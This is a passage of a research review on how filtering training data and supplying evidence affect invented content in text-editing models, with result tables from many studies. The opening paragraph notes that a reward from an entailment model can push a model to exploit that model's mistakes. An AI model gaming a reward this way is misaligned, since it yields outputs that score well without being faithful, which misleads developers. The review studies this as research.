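Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Filtering leaves the overlooked additions in the data, whereas a reward based on the same judgments makes the model more likely to produce whatever scores highly, including text that exploits the entailment model's mistakes. This is most likely to happen with elaborations, because the scoring rule requires twice the length without any new information. When the team added the automatic comparisons, the score for entailment by the source rose from 0.97 to 0.99 on these requests, while the length ratio stayed at about 4.2.

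*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) found this kind of bias in machine translation. It compared translation models trained on data selected with different automatic scores. Each model did especially well on the score used to select its data and on related scores. Models trained on filtered data also usually beat those trained on random samples on other scores, including simple measures of word overlap. The filters did help, but the biased scores made it hard to tell which filter was best.

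The clearest gains from the reward were in the entailment scores it was designed to raise. RewriteLM's other automatic scores changed little. SARI was 40.9 for the fine-tuned model and 40.7 for the one trained with the reward, while another measure of overlap with the human rewrites stayed at 9.64. A third, which looks only at changed sentences, rose from 39.4 to 40.1. These measures don't test faithfulness, so they can't rule out an improvement in it.

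Shu and colleagues also used the largest PaLM 2 model to pick the better output in each pair. The RewriteLM trained with reinforcement learning won 67% of its comparisons, while the human rewrites won 55% of theirs. The researchers noticed that this judge strongly favored model-written text over human-written text. It is also closely related to the model it was judging, so it may miss some of the same errors.

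Filtering with one kind of method and evaluating with another would reduce the problem. Honovich and colleagues found that entailment models and methods based on question answering often make different mistakes, and that averaging three of the best methods raised the ranking score from 81.5 to 86.0. However, some question-answering methods contain an entailment model. Human checks of the outputs are slower but don't depend on either kind of method.

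## Whether cleaner training data reduces invented content, tested on restaurant descriptions

The CoEdIT developers didn't compare models trained with and without their filter. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) reports such a comparison for a related task, writing restaurant descriptions from lists of facts. Cleaning the training data removed up to 97% of the errors, but nearly all of those errors were omissions, so the figure is little evidence about invented content. The paper's detailed results and later experiments with larger models provide evidence on invention.

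### Repairing the restaurant data

The E2E dataset pairs each list of facts about a restaurant with about eight descriptions written by crowd workers. The lists draw on eight attributes, such as the price range, the area and whether the place suits families. Workers often left facts out or added others, and up to 40% of the pairs have such a mismatch.

One list gives seven facts about Cotto, a coffee shop that serves English food for less than £20, has a low customer rating, and is by the river near The Portland Arms. A worker described it as a low-rated coffee shop that serves English food in the city centre, near The Portland Arms. This omits the price and gets the area wrong. The slot error rate (SER) counts such mistakes, where a slot is one attribute:

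SER = (added + missing + wrong) / number of facts in the list

For this description it is (0 + 1 + 1) / 7, or 29%. If the worker had also called Cotto family-friendly, it would be 3/7, or 43%.

Dušek and colleagues repaired the lists, not the descriptions. Their program searched each description for typical wordings of each attribute, then changed the list to match. For Cotto, it deleted the price and moved the shop to the city centre. They discarded no pairs for being wrong, but removed a fifth of the training pairs for overlapping with the test set. The equivalent repair for the clinic pair would be to mention March in the source or the instruction, so that the model learns to use a date it was given.

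In a manual check of 200 repaired pairs, 39 still had at least one error. The program failed to recognise the phrase "a price range of £20" in another description of Cotto and deleted the price from the list, so a model trained on the repaired pair learns to add a price that the list doesn't contain.

Toyama, Sudoh and Nakamura (2022), in *E2E Refined Dataset*, later corrected the data by hand and counted the errors in the training pairs:

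| Error in the description | Original pairs | Pairs after the automatic repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | 10,931 | 23 |
| Added fact | 10,028 | 4,475 |
| Wrong value | 9,290 | 5,795 |

The repair removed almost every omission but only about half of the additions. Some of the remaining errors may be differences in labelling, because Toyama and colleagues also changed the list of permitted values.

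### What cleaning did to omissions and additions

Dušek and colleagues trained two systems from random initial settings, so both learned only from these pairs. The first, TGen, produces several candidate descriptions, and a reranker picks the one that seems to have the fewest errors. They tested TGen without a reranker, with the usual one, and with the cleaning program as the reranker. They also tried cleaning only the omissions or only the additions in its training data. The second system, SC-LSTM, has a learned gate that controls which facts it expresses. The numbers below are percentages of slots, averaged over five runs.

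| Training data | System | Original test: added | Missing | Wrong | SER | Cleaned test: added | Missing | Wrong | SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | TGen, no reranker | 0.06 | 15.77 | 0.11 | 15.94 | 0.34 | 9.81 | 0.15 | 10.31 |
| Original | TGen | 0.14 | 4.11 | 0.03 | 4.27 | 0.40 | 3.59 | 0.07 | 4.05 |
| Original | TGen, program as reranker | 0.04 | 1.75 | 0.01 | 1.80 | 0.21 | 1.99 | 0.05 | 2.24 |
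| Original | SC-LSTM | 2.79 | 18.90 | 9.79 | 31.51 | 7.73 | 17.76 | 9.52 | 35.03 |
| Cleaned | TGen, no reranker | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.31 | 0.25 | 1.72 |
| Cleaned | TGen | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| Cleaned | TGen, program as reranker | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleaned | SC-LSTM | 3.85 | 17.39 | 8.12 | 29.37 | 7.89 | 15.60 | 8.44 | 31.94 |
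| Only omissions cleaned | TGen, no reranker | 0.14 | 2.26 | 0.22 | 2.61 | 0.43 | 2.84 | 0.26 | 3.52 |
| Only omissions cleaned | TGen | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 1.40 | 0.09 | 1.86 |
| Only omissions cleaned | TGen, program as reranker | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 1.04 | 0.07 | 1.31 |
| Only additions cleaned | TGen, no reranker | 0.01 | 13.08 | 0.00 | 13.09 | 0.02 | 11.58 | 0.02 | 11.62 |
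| Only additions cleaned | TGen | 0.04 | 3.04 | 0.00 | 3.09 | 0.05 | 3.23 | 0.01 | 3.29 |
| Only additions cleaned | TGen, program as reranker | 0.00 | 1.44 | 0.00 | 1.45 | 0.01 | 1.87 | 0.01 | 1.88 |

The 97% reduction is the fall from 4.27 to 0.12 for the usual version of TGen on the original test set. Training on cleaned data without a reranker (0.97) also worked much better than training on noisy data with one (4.27).

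On the same test set, however, additions fell only from 0.14 to 0.10, and without the reranker they rose from 0.06 to 0.20. The likely reason is that the test lists leave little room for additions. They contain 6.9 of the eight attributes on average, and many contain all eight, which leaves nothing to add that the program would count. Toyama and colleagues found only 16 additions in the original test set, compared with 10,028 in the training pairs.

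The cleaned test set has shorter and more varied lists. The total error rate fell less there, from 4.05 to 0.87, but additions fell from 0.40 to 0.07. In the version without a reranker, cleaning only the additions in the training data reduced additions even more, from about 39 to about 2 in 11,547 slots. Cleaning only the omissions left additions roughly unchanged.

Each kind of cleaning mostly reduced its own kind of error, which is good evidence for the argument behind meaning-preserving filters. Dušek and colleagues emphasise that cleaning the omissions had the largest effect on the total, but the first result matters more to someone who wants to stop a model inventing things. The numbers are small, however, and the program would miss an invented detail outside the eight attributes, such as friendly staff.

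It is less clear why TGen omitted so much more than it added, since the training pairs had similar numbers of both mistakes. One possible reason, as in the example about closures, is that writers who add a fact choose among several values, while an omission always looks the same. A system that searches for the most probable text would therefore rarely add anything. Dušek and colleagues suspect that the longer lists in the test set also contributed.

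Cleaning barely helped SC-LSTM, whose error rate on the original test set fell from 31.51 to 29.37 while its additions increased. Dušek and colleagues, who tested this system but didn't build it, think it had trouble scaling to the E2E data. Cleaning raised the number of distinct lists in the training data from 4,862 to 8,362, so some of TGen's improvement may come from more varied examples.

The experiment was only possible because a program could find most of the errors. The list of attributes states exactly what the description should contain, and it covers only eight attributes, most with a handful of possible values. An edit pair has no such list, so someone would have to work out every claim in the source and then recognise each one in new words. Recognising reworded claims is difficult even in a narrow domain, since a program written for restaurant prices could not handle "a price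 range of £20".

### Dropping examples with a high loss

Loss truncation avoids the need for such a list. Kang and Hashimoto had found that headlines with unsupported facts tend to have a higher loss, so they let the model's own loss decide which examples to ignore:

1. Train the model on all the data for a while, because early losses say little about which examples are bad.
2. Keep a record of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and set a cut-off so that a chosen share lies above it.
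3. Continue training, but count the loss of any example above the cut-off as zero.

For headlines, Kang and Hashimoto dropped 60% of the training examples. Crowd workers then rated how much of the information in each headline came from the article. The new model scored 3.79, compared with 3.63 for the human headlines and 3.51 for an ordinary model that searched for its most probable headline. But the new model also generated many headlines and kept only those with the lowest losses, which made its output much less varied. There is no factuality rating for loss truncation alone. Kang and Hashimoto also tried the restaurant data, but measured only word overlap with the human descriptions, which rose from 0.64 to 0.72.

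The method depends on unsupported examples having clearly higher losses. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, checked this on five datasets and found that the losses overlapped too much to separate supported from unsupported examples. Before fine-tuning, the losses of the two groups did not differ significantly. After one pass through the data the averages did differ, but they were still close for the BBC introductions that Maynez and colleagues had examined, at 0.049 and 0.043.

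In one of the medical datasets, for example, many summaries state that "the evidence is current to" some date, which the source doesn't mention. A model soon learns the phrase, so only the date is hard to predict, and the loss of the whole summary stays low. The trained models reproduced the phrase with wrong dates. In that dataset, the average loss was 1.59 for unsupported names, numbers and similar items, and 0.33 for supported ones, so loss was a much stronger signal of unsupported content for single words than for whole summaries.

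Flores and Cohan also tried removing unsupported details from the training data directly. A program looked for dates, numbers, names and medical conditions that were missing from the source, then deleted either the sentence containing them or the whole pair. The table shows the share of outputs with at least one of these unsupported details.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Sentences deleted | Whole pairs deleted |
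|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical summaries) | 69.3% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 37.1% |
| MedEasi (simplified medical sentences) | 35.7% | 4.6% | 7.0% | 9.7% |
| ASSET (simplified Wikipedia sentences) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.8% | 22.3% |
| CNN and Daily Mail (news summaries) | 68.1% | 58.8% | 32.0% | 66.7% |
| XSum (BBC introductions) | 76.9% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 69.3% |

The MedEasi and ASSET tasks are the closest to what an editing model does. Deleting whole pairs cut unsupported items by nearly three quarters on MedEasi but increased them on ASSET. These are single runs, so the increase may be chance. The program that cleaned the data also measured the results, the same problem as with RewriteLM's entailment model. On the news summaries, deleting sentences worked far better than deleting pairs, even though it removed much less text.

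Marked errors can also serve as examples of what not to write. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, trained models on faithful summaries together with unfaithful ones in which the unsupported words were marked. All three of their methods improved faithfulness. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the marked words, worked best, but it requires someone to mark those words first.

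### Why the amount of rewriting matters

A model can also invent fewer facts by rewriting fewer sentences. Suppose two models each edit 1,000 sentences. The first rewrites 600 of them and adds an unsupported fact to 60. The second, trained on filtered pairs, rewrites 300 and adds an unsupported fact to 30. Both models add unsupported facts to 10% of the sentences they rewrite, so the second adds half as many only because it rewrites half as many sentences.

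Filtering out pairs in which the editor added facts can easily leave lighter edits, because editors who add facts often rewrite a lot. In summarization, *FEQA* (2020) reported that factual errors become more common as a summary copies less from its source.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to account for this. They sorted the headline data by how many of each headline's words also appear in the article, split it into quarters and trained a model on each quarter. These models show how faithful a headline tends to be at each level of copying. Three people judged each of 200 outputs per model.

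| Model | Words copied from the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% |

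Loss truncation scored 3.8 points higher than ordinary training, but it also led to more copying. A straight line between the third and fourth quarters gives 87.8% at the same level of copying, slightly better than loss truncation. Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement from such methods comes from copying.

Copying alone doesn't explain the gain of 3.8 points, because going from 76.1% to 79.6% copying along that line adds only 0.6. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that a developer could do as well by selecting headlines according to how much they copy from the article, without looking for errors. This may be because selecting for copying is a crude filter for errors, since a headline with an unsupported "Thursday" contains a word that the article lacks. With 200 outputs per model, a difference of half a point could also be chance.

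The selector shows that a system can copy less and still be more faithful. It generates a headline with each of the four quarter models, then keeps the one that copies least from those a classifier accepts as faithful. The classifier checks the headlines after they are generated, so the selector's success isn't evidence for filtering the training data.

A fair test for editing would need a third model besides the filtered and unfiltered ones. It would train on as many pairs as the filtered model, with the source rewritten just as heavily, but those pairs would still contain unsupported additions. If the filtered model still invented less for the same amount of rewriting, the reduction would be due to the filter.

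### Filtering by what the model already knows

Recent experiments filter general instruction data, which pairs requests such as "Tell me a bio of X" with answers for the model to imitate. These requests usually come without a source text, so the filters look for facts the model hasn't already learned. Training on such facts teaches the model to state things it has no basis for, much as training on the month in the clinic pair does.

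*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter called NOVA. The model answers each request ten times, and NOVA gives a high familiarity score if the answers agree with one another and with the answer in the dataset. A second score rates each example's general quality. The team fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the best 5% of a dataset and checked the claims in the biographies the tuned model wrote.

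| Training data | Factual score for biographies | Score for following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| The full dataset | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Best 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Best 5% by quality and familiarity | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| Best 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |

The biographies didn't get shorter, so the model wasn't simply making fewer claims. The two middle rows are a better comparison than the full dataset because they use the same amount of data. Models trained on the top 5% chosen by each of three older filters, which ignore familiarity, scored between 46.7 and 47.2, achieving more than half of NOVA's gain over the full dataset. Si and colleagues don't report results for a random 5%, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from training on less data. Choosing by familiarity alone reduced errors the most but made the model much worse at following instructions.

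*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) does include a random control. The experiment used three models and three subjects, and gave each version of the training data the same number of claims per example. These are the results for biographies by Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training text | Claims that were correct | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
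| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| The model's own text, random claims kept | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| The model's own text, claims that Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| The model's own text, claims that the model seems to believe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

For the last row, a small classifier read the model's internal activity and predicted whether each claim was true. About half of the total improvement, from 29.6% to 53.4%, came from training on short texts with randomly chosen claims. This is a confound, like copying, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to go wrong. But filtering for support added another 16 points with similar lengths and refusal rates, and it beat random choice for every model and subject. This is the best evidence here that a filter does more than make the output more cautious.

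Training on Wikipedia was less effective than training on the model's own filtered text, even though Wikipedia was the standard for judging what was true. Whether the model has some basis for the training text seems to matter more than whether the text is true.

Refusals can also inflate the results. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on each claim in its training answers and rewrote the answers without the claims it couldn't recall. In biographies of 500 people, the share of supported claims rose from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims fell by half. When they instead removed claims to which the model gave a low probability, the share rose to 45.1%, with only 3 refusals and almost as many supported claims as before (5,043 against 5,061).

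These filters aren't suited to editing models without changes. If a source names an obscure drug and the revision keeps the name, the pair is a good example of faithful editing, even if the model hasn't learned about the drug. The filter would need to check whether the source supports a fact as well as whether the model has already learned it.

### Errors from error-free training text

Perfect filtering might still not be enough. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training leads to errors even if the training text contains none. They compare writing a valid response with the apparently easier task of recognising one. In the recognition task, half the responses are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors. A language model can do this task if one counts every response above a certain probability as valid. For any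 prompt c, let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (largest V / smallest E) − δ

where δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. A model is calibrated, in this sense, if it gives the responses above the cut-off about as much total probability as the training data do. Training with the log loss tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down.

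Birthdays are the standard example, with 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model wasn't trained on the birthdays in question and its training data always give a date, it can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, so it misclassifies nearly half of the responses. The error rate is then at least 2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − δ, or about 99% minus δ. This is consistent with guessing, which is right one time in 365. Some facts also appear in the training data too rarely to help. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown that for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be close to the share that appear exactly once in the training data.

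A model can avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it isn't calibrated. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) similarly describes how perfect calibration on rare facts could force a model to give some probability to false statements.

Much of this doesn't carry over to editing. A model fixing the grammar of the clinic sentence has all the information it needs, and "in March" is easy to recognise as unsupported because the source doesn't contain it. The misclassification rate could therefore be close to zero, and the bound would then allow a model with no errors. A sentence may also have as many acceptable rewordings as plausible errors, which would make the second term at least 1 and the bound useless. Calibration does carry over, since fine-tuning uses the same log loss, but it is harmless if the training pairs never add anything to the source.

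A filter tries to satisfy the assumption that the training text is free of errors. For editing, "valid" has to mean supported by the source, so the clinic pair is invalid even if the clinic did close in March. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error leaves out context hidden from the model. The notice on the door is an example of such context.

The most directly applicable part of the argument is about models that are bad at a task. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, gets it right. An editing model can misread its source in a similar way, as CoEdIT did when it wrote that fives came from racquet sports. Removing additions from the training data would not necessarily prevent such misreadings. When a user asks for an explanation of a technical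 term, the model has to rely on its memory, so the argument about birthdays applies again.

An editing model can leave a sentence unchanged, which is a safe option comparable to answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. SARI creates a similar incentive by rewarding a model for correctly guessing an editor's unsupported addition.

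## How Text Editing by Command keeps fact-changing edits and supplies evidence

A meaning-preserving filter discards the clinic pair. A developer could instead keep the pair and show the model the notice on the door, so that the model can copy the month instead of guessing it. Faltings, Galley and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *Text Editing by Command*. They were mostly interested in edits that change the meaning, including the factual updates that CoEdIT's developers later tried to exclude.

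### How the edits got their commands and evidence

Faltings and colleagues compared successive versions of English Wikipedia articles and kept the revisions that changed a single sentence, which gave them nearly 12 million edits. The editor's comment on each revision serves as the user's command. Because only one sentence changed, the comment probably describes that change.

To find evidence, a program searched the web for the article and section titles, together with rare words from the revised sentence. It collected the preview text of up to 200 results and discarded any that overlapped heavily with the revised sentence, since many results were copies of Wikipedia. It then put the most relevant previews first and kept 512 tokens.

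One edit changes the year of a marriage from 1874 to 1871, with the comment "correct year of marriage (did not fit NSW records)". A model given only the sentence has no basis for changing 1874. But an automatic classifier labelled most of the edits (57%) as fluency edits, which include formatting, and 25% as content edits. Only 1.6% updated a fact because new information had become available.

The model, a version of T5, receives the sentence, the text around it, the command and the evidence. Faltings and colleagues trained it on a million edits and tested what happens when some of these inputs are missing.

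| What the model receives | Outputs identical to the human edit | F1 for the changed words |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence alone | 17% | 0.23 |
| Everything except the evidence | 18% | 0.24 |
| Everything except the command | 20% | 0.28 |
| Everything | 30% | 0.41 |

The command and the evidence are far more useful together than apart. The model needs a command such as "add birthdate" to identify which fact the user wants, and it needs the evidence to find the date. Even with all its inputs, the model exactly reproduced only 10% of content edits, compared with 36% of fluency edits. Exact matching is a harsh standard for content edits, since there are many good ways to add a fact to a sentence.

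The results probably overstate how well the model would do in practice, because the search for evidence used words from the revised sentence, which a real user doesn't have yet. Faltings and colleagues assume that the user would supply relevant evidence.

Text Editing by Command also doesn't discard edits that the evidence doesn't support. When crowd workers compared the model's edits with the human ones on 200 examples, 36% of judgments rated the model's edit more faithful to the evidence and 29% the human edit. Some of the human edits therefore probably contain information that the evidence lacks, and a model trained on them still learns to guess information it wasn't given.

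The model can also get a fact wrong even when the evidence is clear. In a demonstration, the user asks it to add Geoffrey Hinton's birthdate. It writes "born 1946", although the evidence gives the year as 1947 twice.

### PEER and the invented scandal

In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a larger model on about five million Wikipedia edits, each with up to three documents. They used pages cited in the edited paragraphs where possible and searched a large collection of web pages for the rest. They removed edits that were made by bots or later reverted. These filters should remove a lot of vandalism, but they would usually keep a true addition that none of the documents mentions.

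PEER matched the human edit exactly in 23.1% of cases, compared with 19.8% without documents, 18.0% without commands, and 13.5% without either. Here each input helps by itself, perhaps because the documents include pages that the editor cited, which reveal what the edit is about. The search for further documents again used the revised text.

In one session, Schick and colleagues had PEER write an encyclopedia entry about itself from three documents, then told it to "Add info on the scandal". None of the documents mentions a scandal, so PEER invented one about internet censorship. In the next round, without a command, it produced the plan "remove unsourced claim" and deleted the scandal, but a user who stopped one round earlier would have kept it. Wikipedia editors add information on request and remove claims without sources, so it isn't surprising that a model trained on their edits does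 both.

Schick and colleagues found many other false or unsupported statements when they read PEER's output. They warn that its citations could make such statements look more trustworthy.

### How FRUIT checks whether the evidence supports an update

Logan, Passos and colleagues (2021), in *FRUIT*, focused more on whether the evidence supports each update. They compared the introductions of Wikipedia articles at two dates, about a year apart for the training data. Their filter is nearly the reverse of CoEdIT's, because it keeps an article only if the new version mentions a person, place or other entity that the old one did not. The evidence consists of sentences, table rows and list entries about the article's subject that editors added to other Wikipedia articles in the same period.

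A program counts an updated sentence as supported if the sentence and a piece of evidence mention the same new entity. By this rule, only a third of the updates had support. The others were either superficial changes or new claims without evidence, and Logan and colleagues acknowledge that such claims can teach a model to hallucinate. They left these claims in the training data, but nine annotators deleted them by hand from a test set of 914 articles. This took about 500 hours, or roughly half an hour per article.

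The annotators kept 84.5% of the program's links between updates and evidence, so the rule works fairly well for finding relevant evidence. But it is a weak test of whether the evidence supports the update, because a sentence that names the right governor but gives the wrong year would pass.

Logan and colleagues trained a model called EdiT5 to list the pieces of evidence for each new sentence before writing it. Its outputs contained an average of 1.54 tokens from names and similar items that appear in neither the article nor the evidence, compared with 1.89 without this step.

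Text Editing by Command also reports a manual review of 100 outputs from the largest version of its model. In 50, the evidence supported everything the model had added, although 22 of these left out something that the human update included. Another 35 contained at least one unsupported claim, most often a wrong number or date. In 14, the model changed nothing.

### "Is there any addition?" and "Is the addition supported?"

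A meaning-preserving filter keeps a source-revision pair if the source entails the revision. A filter that also uses evidence would keep a pair if each claim in the revision follows from the source or the evidence.

| Edit | Evidence supplied | Kept if the filter rejects any addition? | Kept if the filter rejects unsupported additions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grammar correction | None | Yes | Yes |
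| "In March" added to the clinic sentence | None | No | No |
| "In March" added to the clinic sentence | The notice on the door | No | Yes |
| A former office-holder's name replaced | An article about the successor | No | Yes |
| The warning about kidney disease deleted | Any | Yes | Yes |

The evidence filter keeps examples from which a model can learn to correct facts. Like a one-way entailment check, it ignores deletions. It needs evidence for every pair that adds something, and users must supply evidence again when they use the model.

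Corrections cause another problem if the filter joins the source and the evidence into one text and checks whether that text entails the revision. If the source names the old office-holder and the evidence names the new one, the joined text contradicts itself. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, and an entailment model's output on one is hard to predict. Checking each claim in the revision against the source and the evidence separately avoids this, but then a revision could keep the old claim, add the new one and pass, because the source supports the old claim and the evidence supports the new one. The filter would also have to reject revisions that keep a claim the evidence contradicts.

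None of the three projects trained the same model with and without a filter that removes unsupported edits, so there is no direct measure of how much such a filter would reduce hallucination. As with CoEdIT, the argument for filtering is plausible but untested.

### An outdated office-holder in both designs

In March 2021, Holli Sullivan succeeded Connie Lawson as Indiana's secretary of state. Suppose that a month later a user pastes in "The secretary of state of Indiana are Connie Lawson." An editor that preserves meaning would change "are" to "is". The sentence would still be false, and the correct grammar may make readers less likely to question it.

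A general-purpose model might know about the change and still not mention it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports that routine task requests suppressed factual corrections in all eight models tested. Models also have trouble finding real errors when asked to. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an F1 of only 16.9 out of 100 at identifying the wrong words in 147 cases taken from published corrections.

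An evidence-based editor could receive the same sentence with the command "update the office-holder" and a Wikipedia passage saying that Governor Eric Holcomb appointed Sullivan to serve out Lawson's term. A good editor returns "The secretary of state of Indiana is Holli Sullivan." But the passage names three people, and a weaker editor could pick Holcomb.

Logan and colleagues show how EdiT5 used this evidence to update Sullivan's own article. The article began by describing Sullivan as a member of the Indiana House of Representatives, and the evidence included a table with the date Sullivan took office, March 16, 2021. EdiT5 correctly added that Holcomb had appointed Sullivan to serve out Lawson's term, but dated the appointment to January 2020, more than a year before the February 2021 date that the same sentence gives for Lawson's resignation announcement. EdiT5 also left the opening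 sentence unchanged, so the article still described Sullivan as a serving member of the House.

The evidence can be out of date. If the user's sentence correctly names Sullivan and the search finds an older page about Lawson, the editor may replace the right name with the wrong one. A filter that checks whether the evidence supports an edit would keep this one. Supplying evidence lets an editor correct the source, but the accuracy of the output then depends on the accuracy of the evidence.

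### How reliable evidence-based editing is now

Newer editing models are good at finding the facts they need. In *WINELL*, Gangi Reddy, Dixit and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on Wikipedia edits, each paired with the online source that probably prompted it. On a test set covering more than 600 subjects, the model included 91.7% of the facts that the human editor had taken from the source, up from 80.0% before fine-tuning. Of the commentary that the human had left out, it copied 18.7%, down from 32.5% before fine-tuning. GPT-4o copied 53.1%. A filter that checks whether the source supports an edit wouldn't remove this commentary, because it comes from the source. Human edits seem to be a good way to teach a model what to ignore, which is a reason to keep them in the training data.

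These scores don't measure how many facts are invented. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (Martin and Van Durme, 2026) measures how many claims in the updated text have support. Its system breaks the new sources into short claims and labels each one as already covered by the document, in conflict with it or absent from it. Only absent claims go into the rewrite. The paper compares this with giving the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, the raw source text.

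| Task | Supported claims, raw text | Supported claims, sorted first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles, with facts from other languages | 83.7% | 87.8% |
| Reports, with later sources | 62.0% | 72.9% |
| Reports, with contradictory sources | 66.6% | 81.1% |

Sorting the claims first helps, but between 12% and 27% of the claims in the updated reports still lacked support, according to an automatic check. Before the update, over 90% of the claims had support. The updated reports were also more than four times as long as the originals, which gave the model many chances to make mistakes.

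Correcting errors can also damage correct claims. *FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for evidence on each claim in an answer, estimates whether the claim is true and rewrites the answer. People checked 30 of its corrections and found that it had fixed 67.4% of the incorrect claims but failed to preserve 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 incorrect claims and 4.4 correct ones, so the average rewrite fixed about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims. A lost claim isn't necessarily a new error, because the system may have dropped it.

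Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also gave the system 100 true claims, each with some evidence for it and some against, much like the correct sentence about Sullivan paired with an old page about Lawson. The system should leave these claims unchanged. According to an AI judge, it preserved the meaning in 87% of cases with Mixtral, 78% with Granite and 60% with Llama 3.3. These models are fairly old, and current ones would probably do better.

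Martin and Van Durme avoid this risk by leaving conflicts to a human reviewer. Their experiments had no reviewer, so the system withheld every conflicting claim. Given the outdated sentence about Lawson and the passage about Sullivan, the system should detect the conflict, flag it and leave Lawson's name in place until someone approves the change. They haven't yet tested whether seeing the flagged claims makes human editors faster or more accurate.

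## What happens when an editing model must keep the point of an offensive text

Supplying evidence can help an editing model correct a false statement, but it helps little when the text is hateful or meant to deceive. A faithful edit keeps the hatred or deception, and fixing the grammar may even make the text more effective. The claims about harm in the CoEdIT and G-SPEED papers don't account for this.

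### Harm from the source and harm from the edit

Suppose a scammer asks an editing model to correct the grammar of "Your account have been suspend, please to confirm you password." The corrected message makes the same false claim, so each version entails the other, and an entailment filter would keep the pair in the training data.

An edited text carries over the harm the original would have done anyway, and any harm beyond that is added harm. If more people believe a scam message once its grammar is correct, the edit has added harm without adding any information.

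| Edit | Main source of harm | Would a perfect two-way entailment filter discard the pair? |
|---|---|---|
| A threatening letter gets its spelling fixed | The original text | No |
| A scam message becomes fluent | The original text and the better grammar | No |
| A wrong closing date appears in the clinic sentence | The edit | Yes |
| The leaflet loses its warning about kidney disease | The edit | Yes |
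| "The idiots on the council closed the library" loses "idiots" | The edit reduces harm | Yes |

A filter on training edits can therefore reduce only the added harm from changed information. The harm from better grammar remains, because the developers are training the model to improve grammar.

The last row shows that a strict filter can be slightly counterproductive. The politer sentence no longer implies that anyone is an idiot, so it doesn't entail the original, and the filter discards an example that could teach a model to tone down insults. CoEdIT keeps some examples of this kind among its pairs for neutral wording.

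### Rewarding politeness and similarity together

In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026) tried to make arguments more appropriate without losing the writer's point. They count an argument as inappropriate if it appeals to toxic emotions, doesn't take the discussion seriously, is hard to understand or has severe spelling mistakes, so the category is much wider than hate speech.

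They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 35,537 inappropriate arguments from online debates. The model proposed eight sets of edits for each argument, and training made the higher-scoring sets more likely. Each edit replaces one stretch of text and has to pass three checks:

- **Similarity:** An embedding model compares the sentence before and after the edit. The similarity must be above 0.6757.
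- **Fluency:** A classifier judges whether the edit made the sentence less fluent. It learned from IteraTeR's fluency edits, the same edits in reverse, and judgments by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- **Conformity:** A tiny language model looks at the sequence of kept, deleted, added and substituted tokens, without seeing the words. The sequence must be no more unusual than nearly all of the human edits in IteraTeR.

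Ziegenbein and colleagues call an edit human-like if it passes all three. The reward for a set of edits is

R = 0.5 × A + 0.5 × H

where H is the share of edits that are human-like. To get A, a program applies only those edits, and a fourth classifier scores the resulting argument for appropriateness from 0 to 1. If no edit is human-like, A is 0.

A model that replaces an insulting argument with a polite one on another subject therefore gets no reward if the replacement fails the similarity check.

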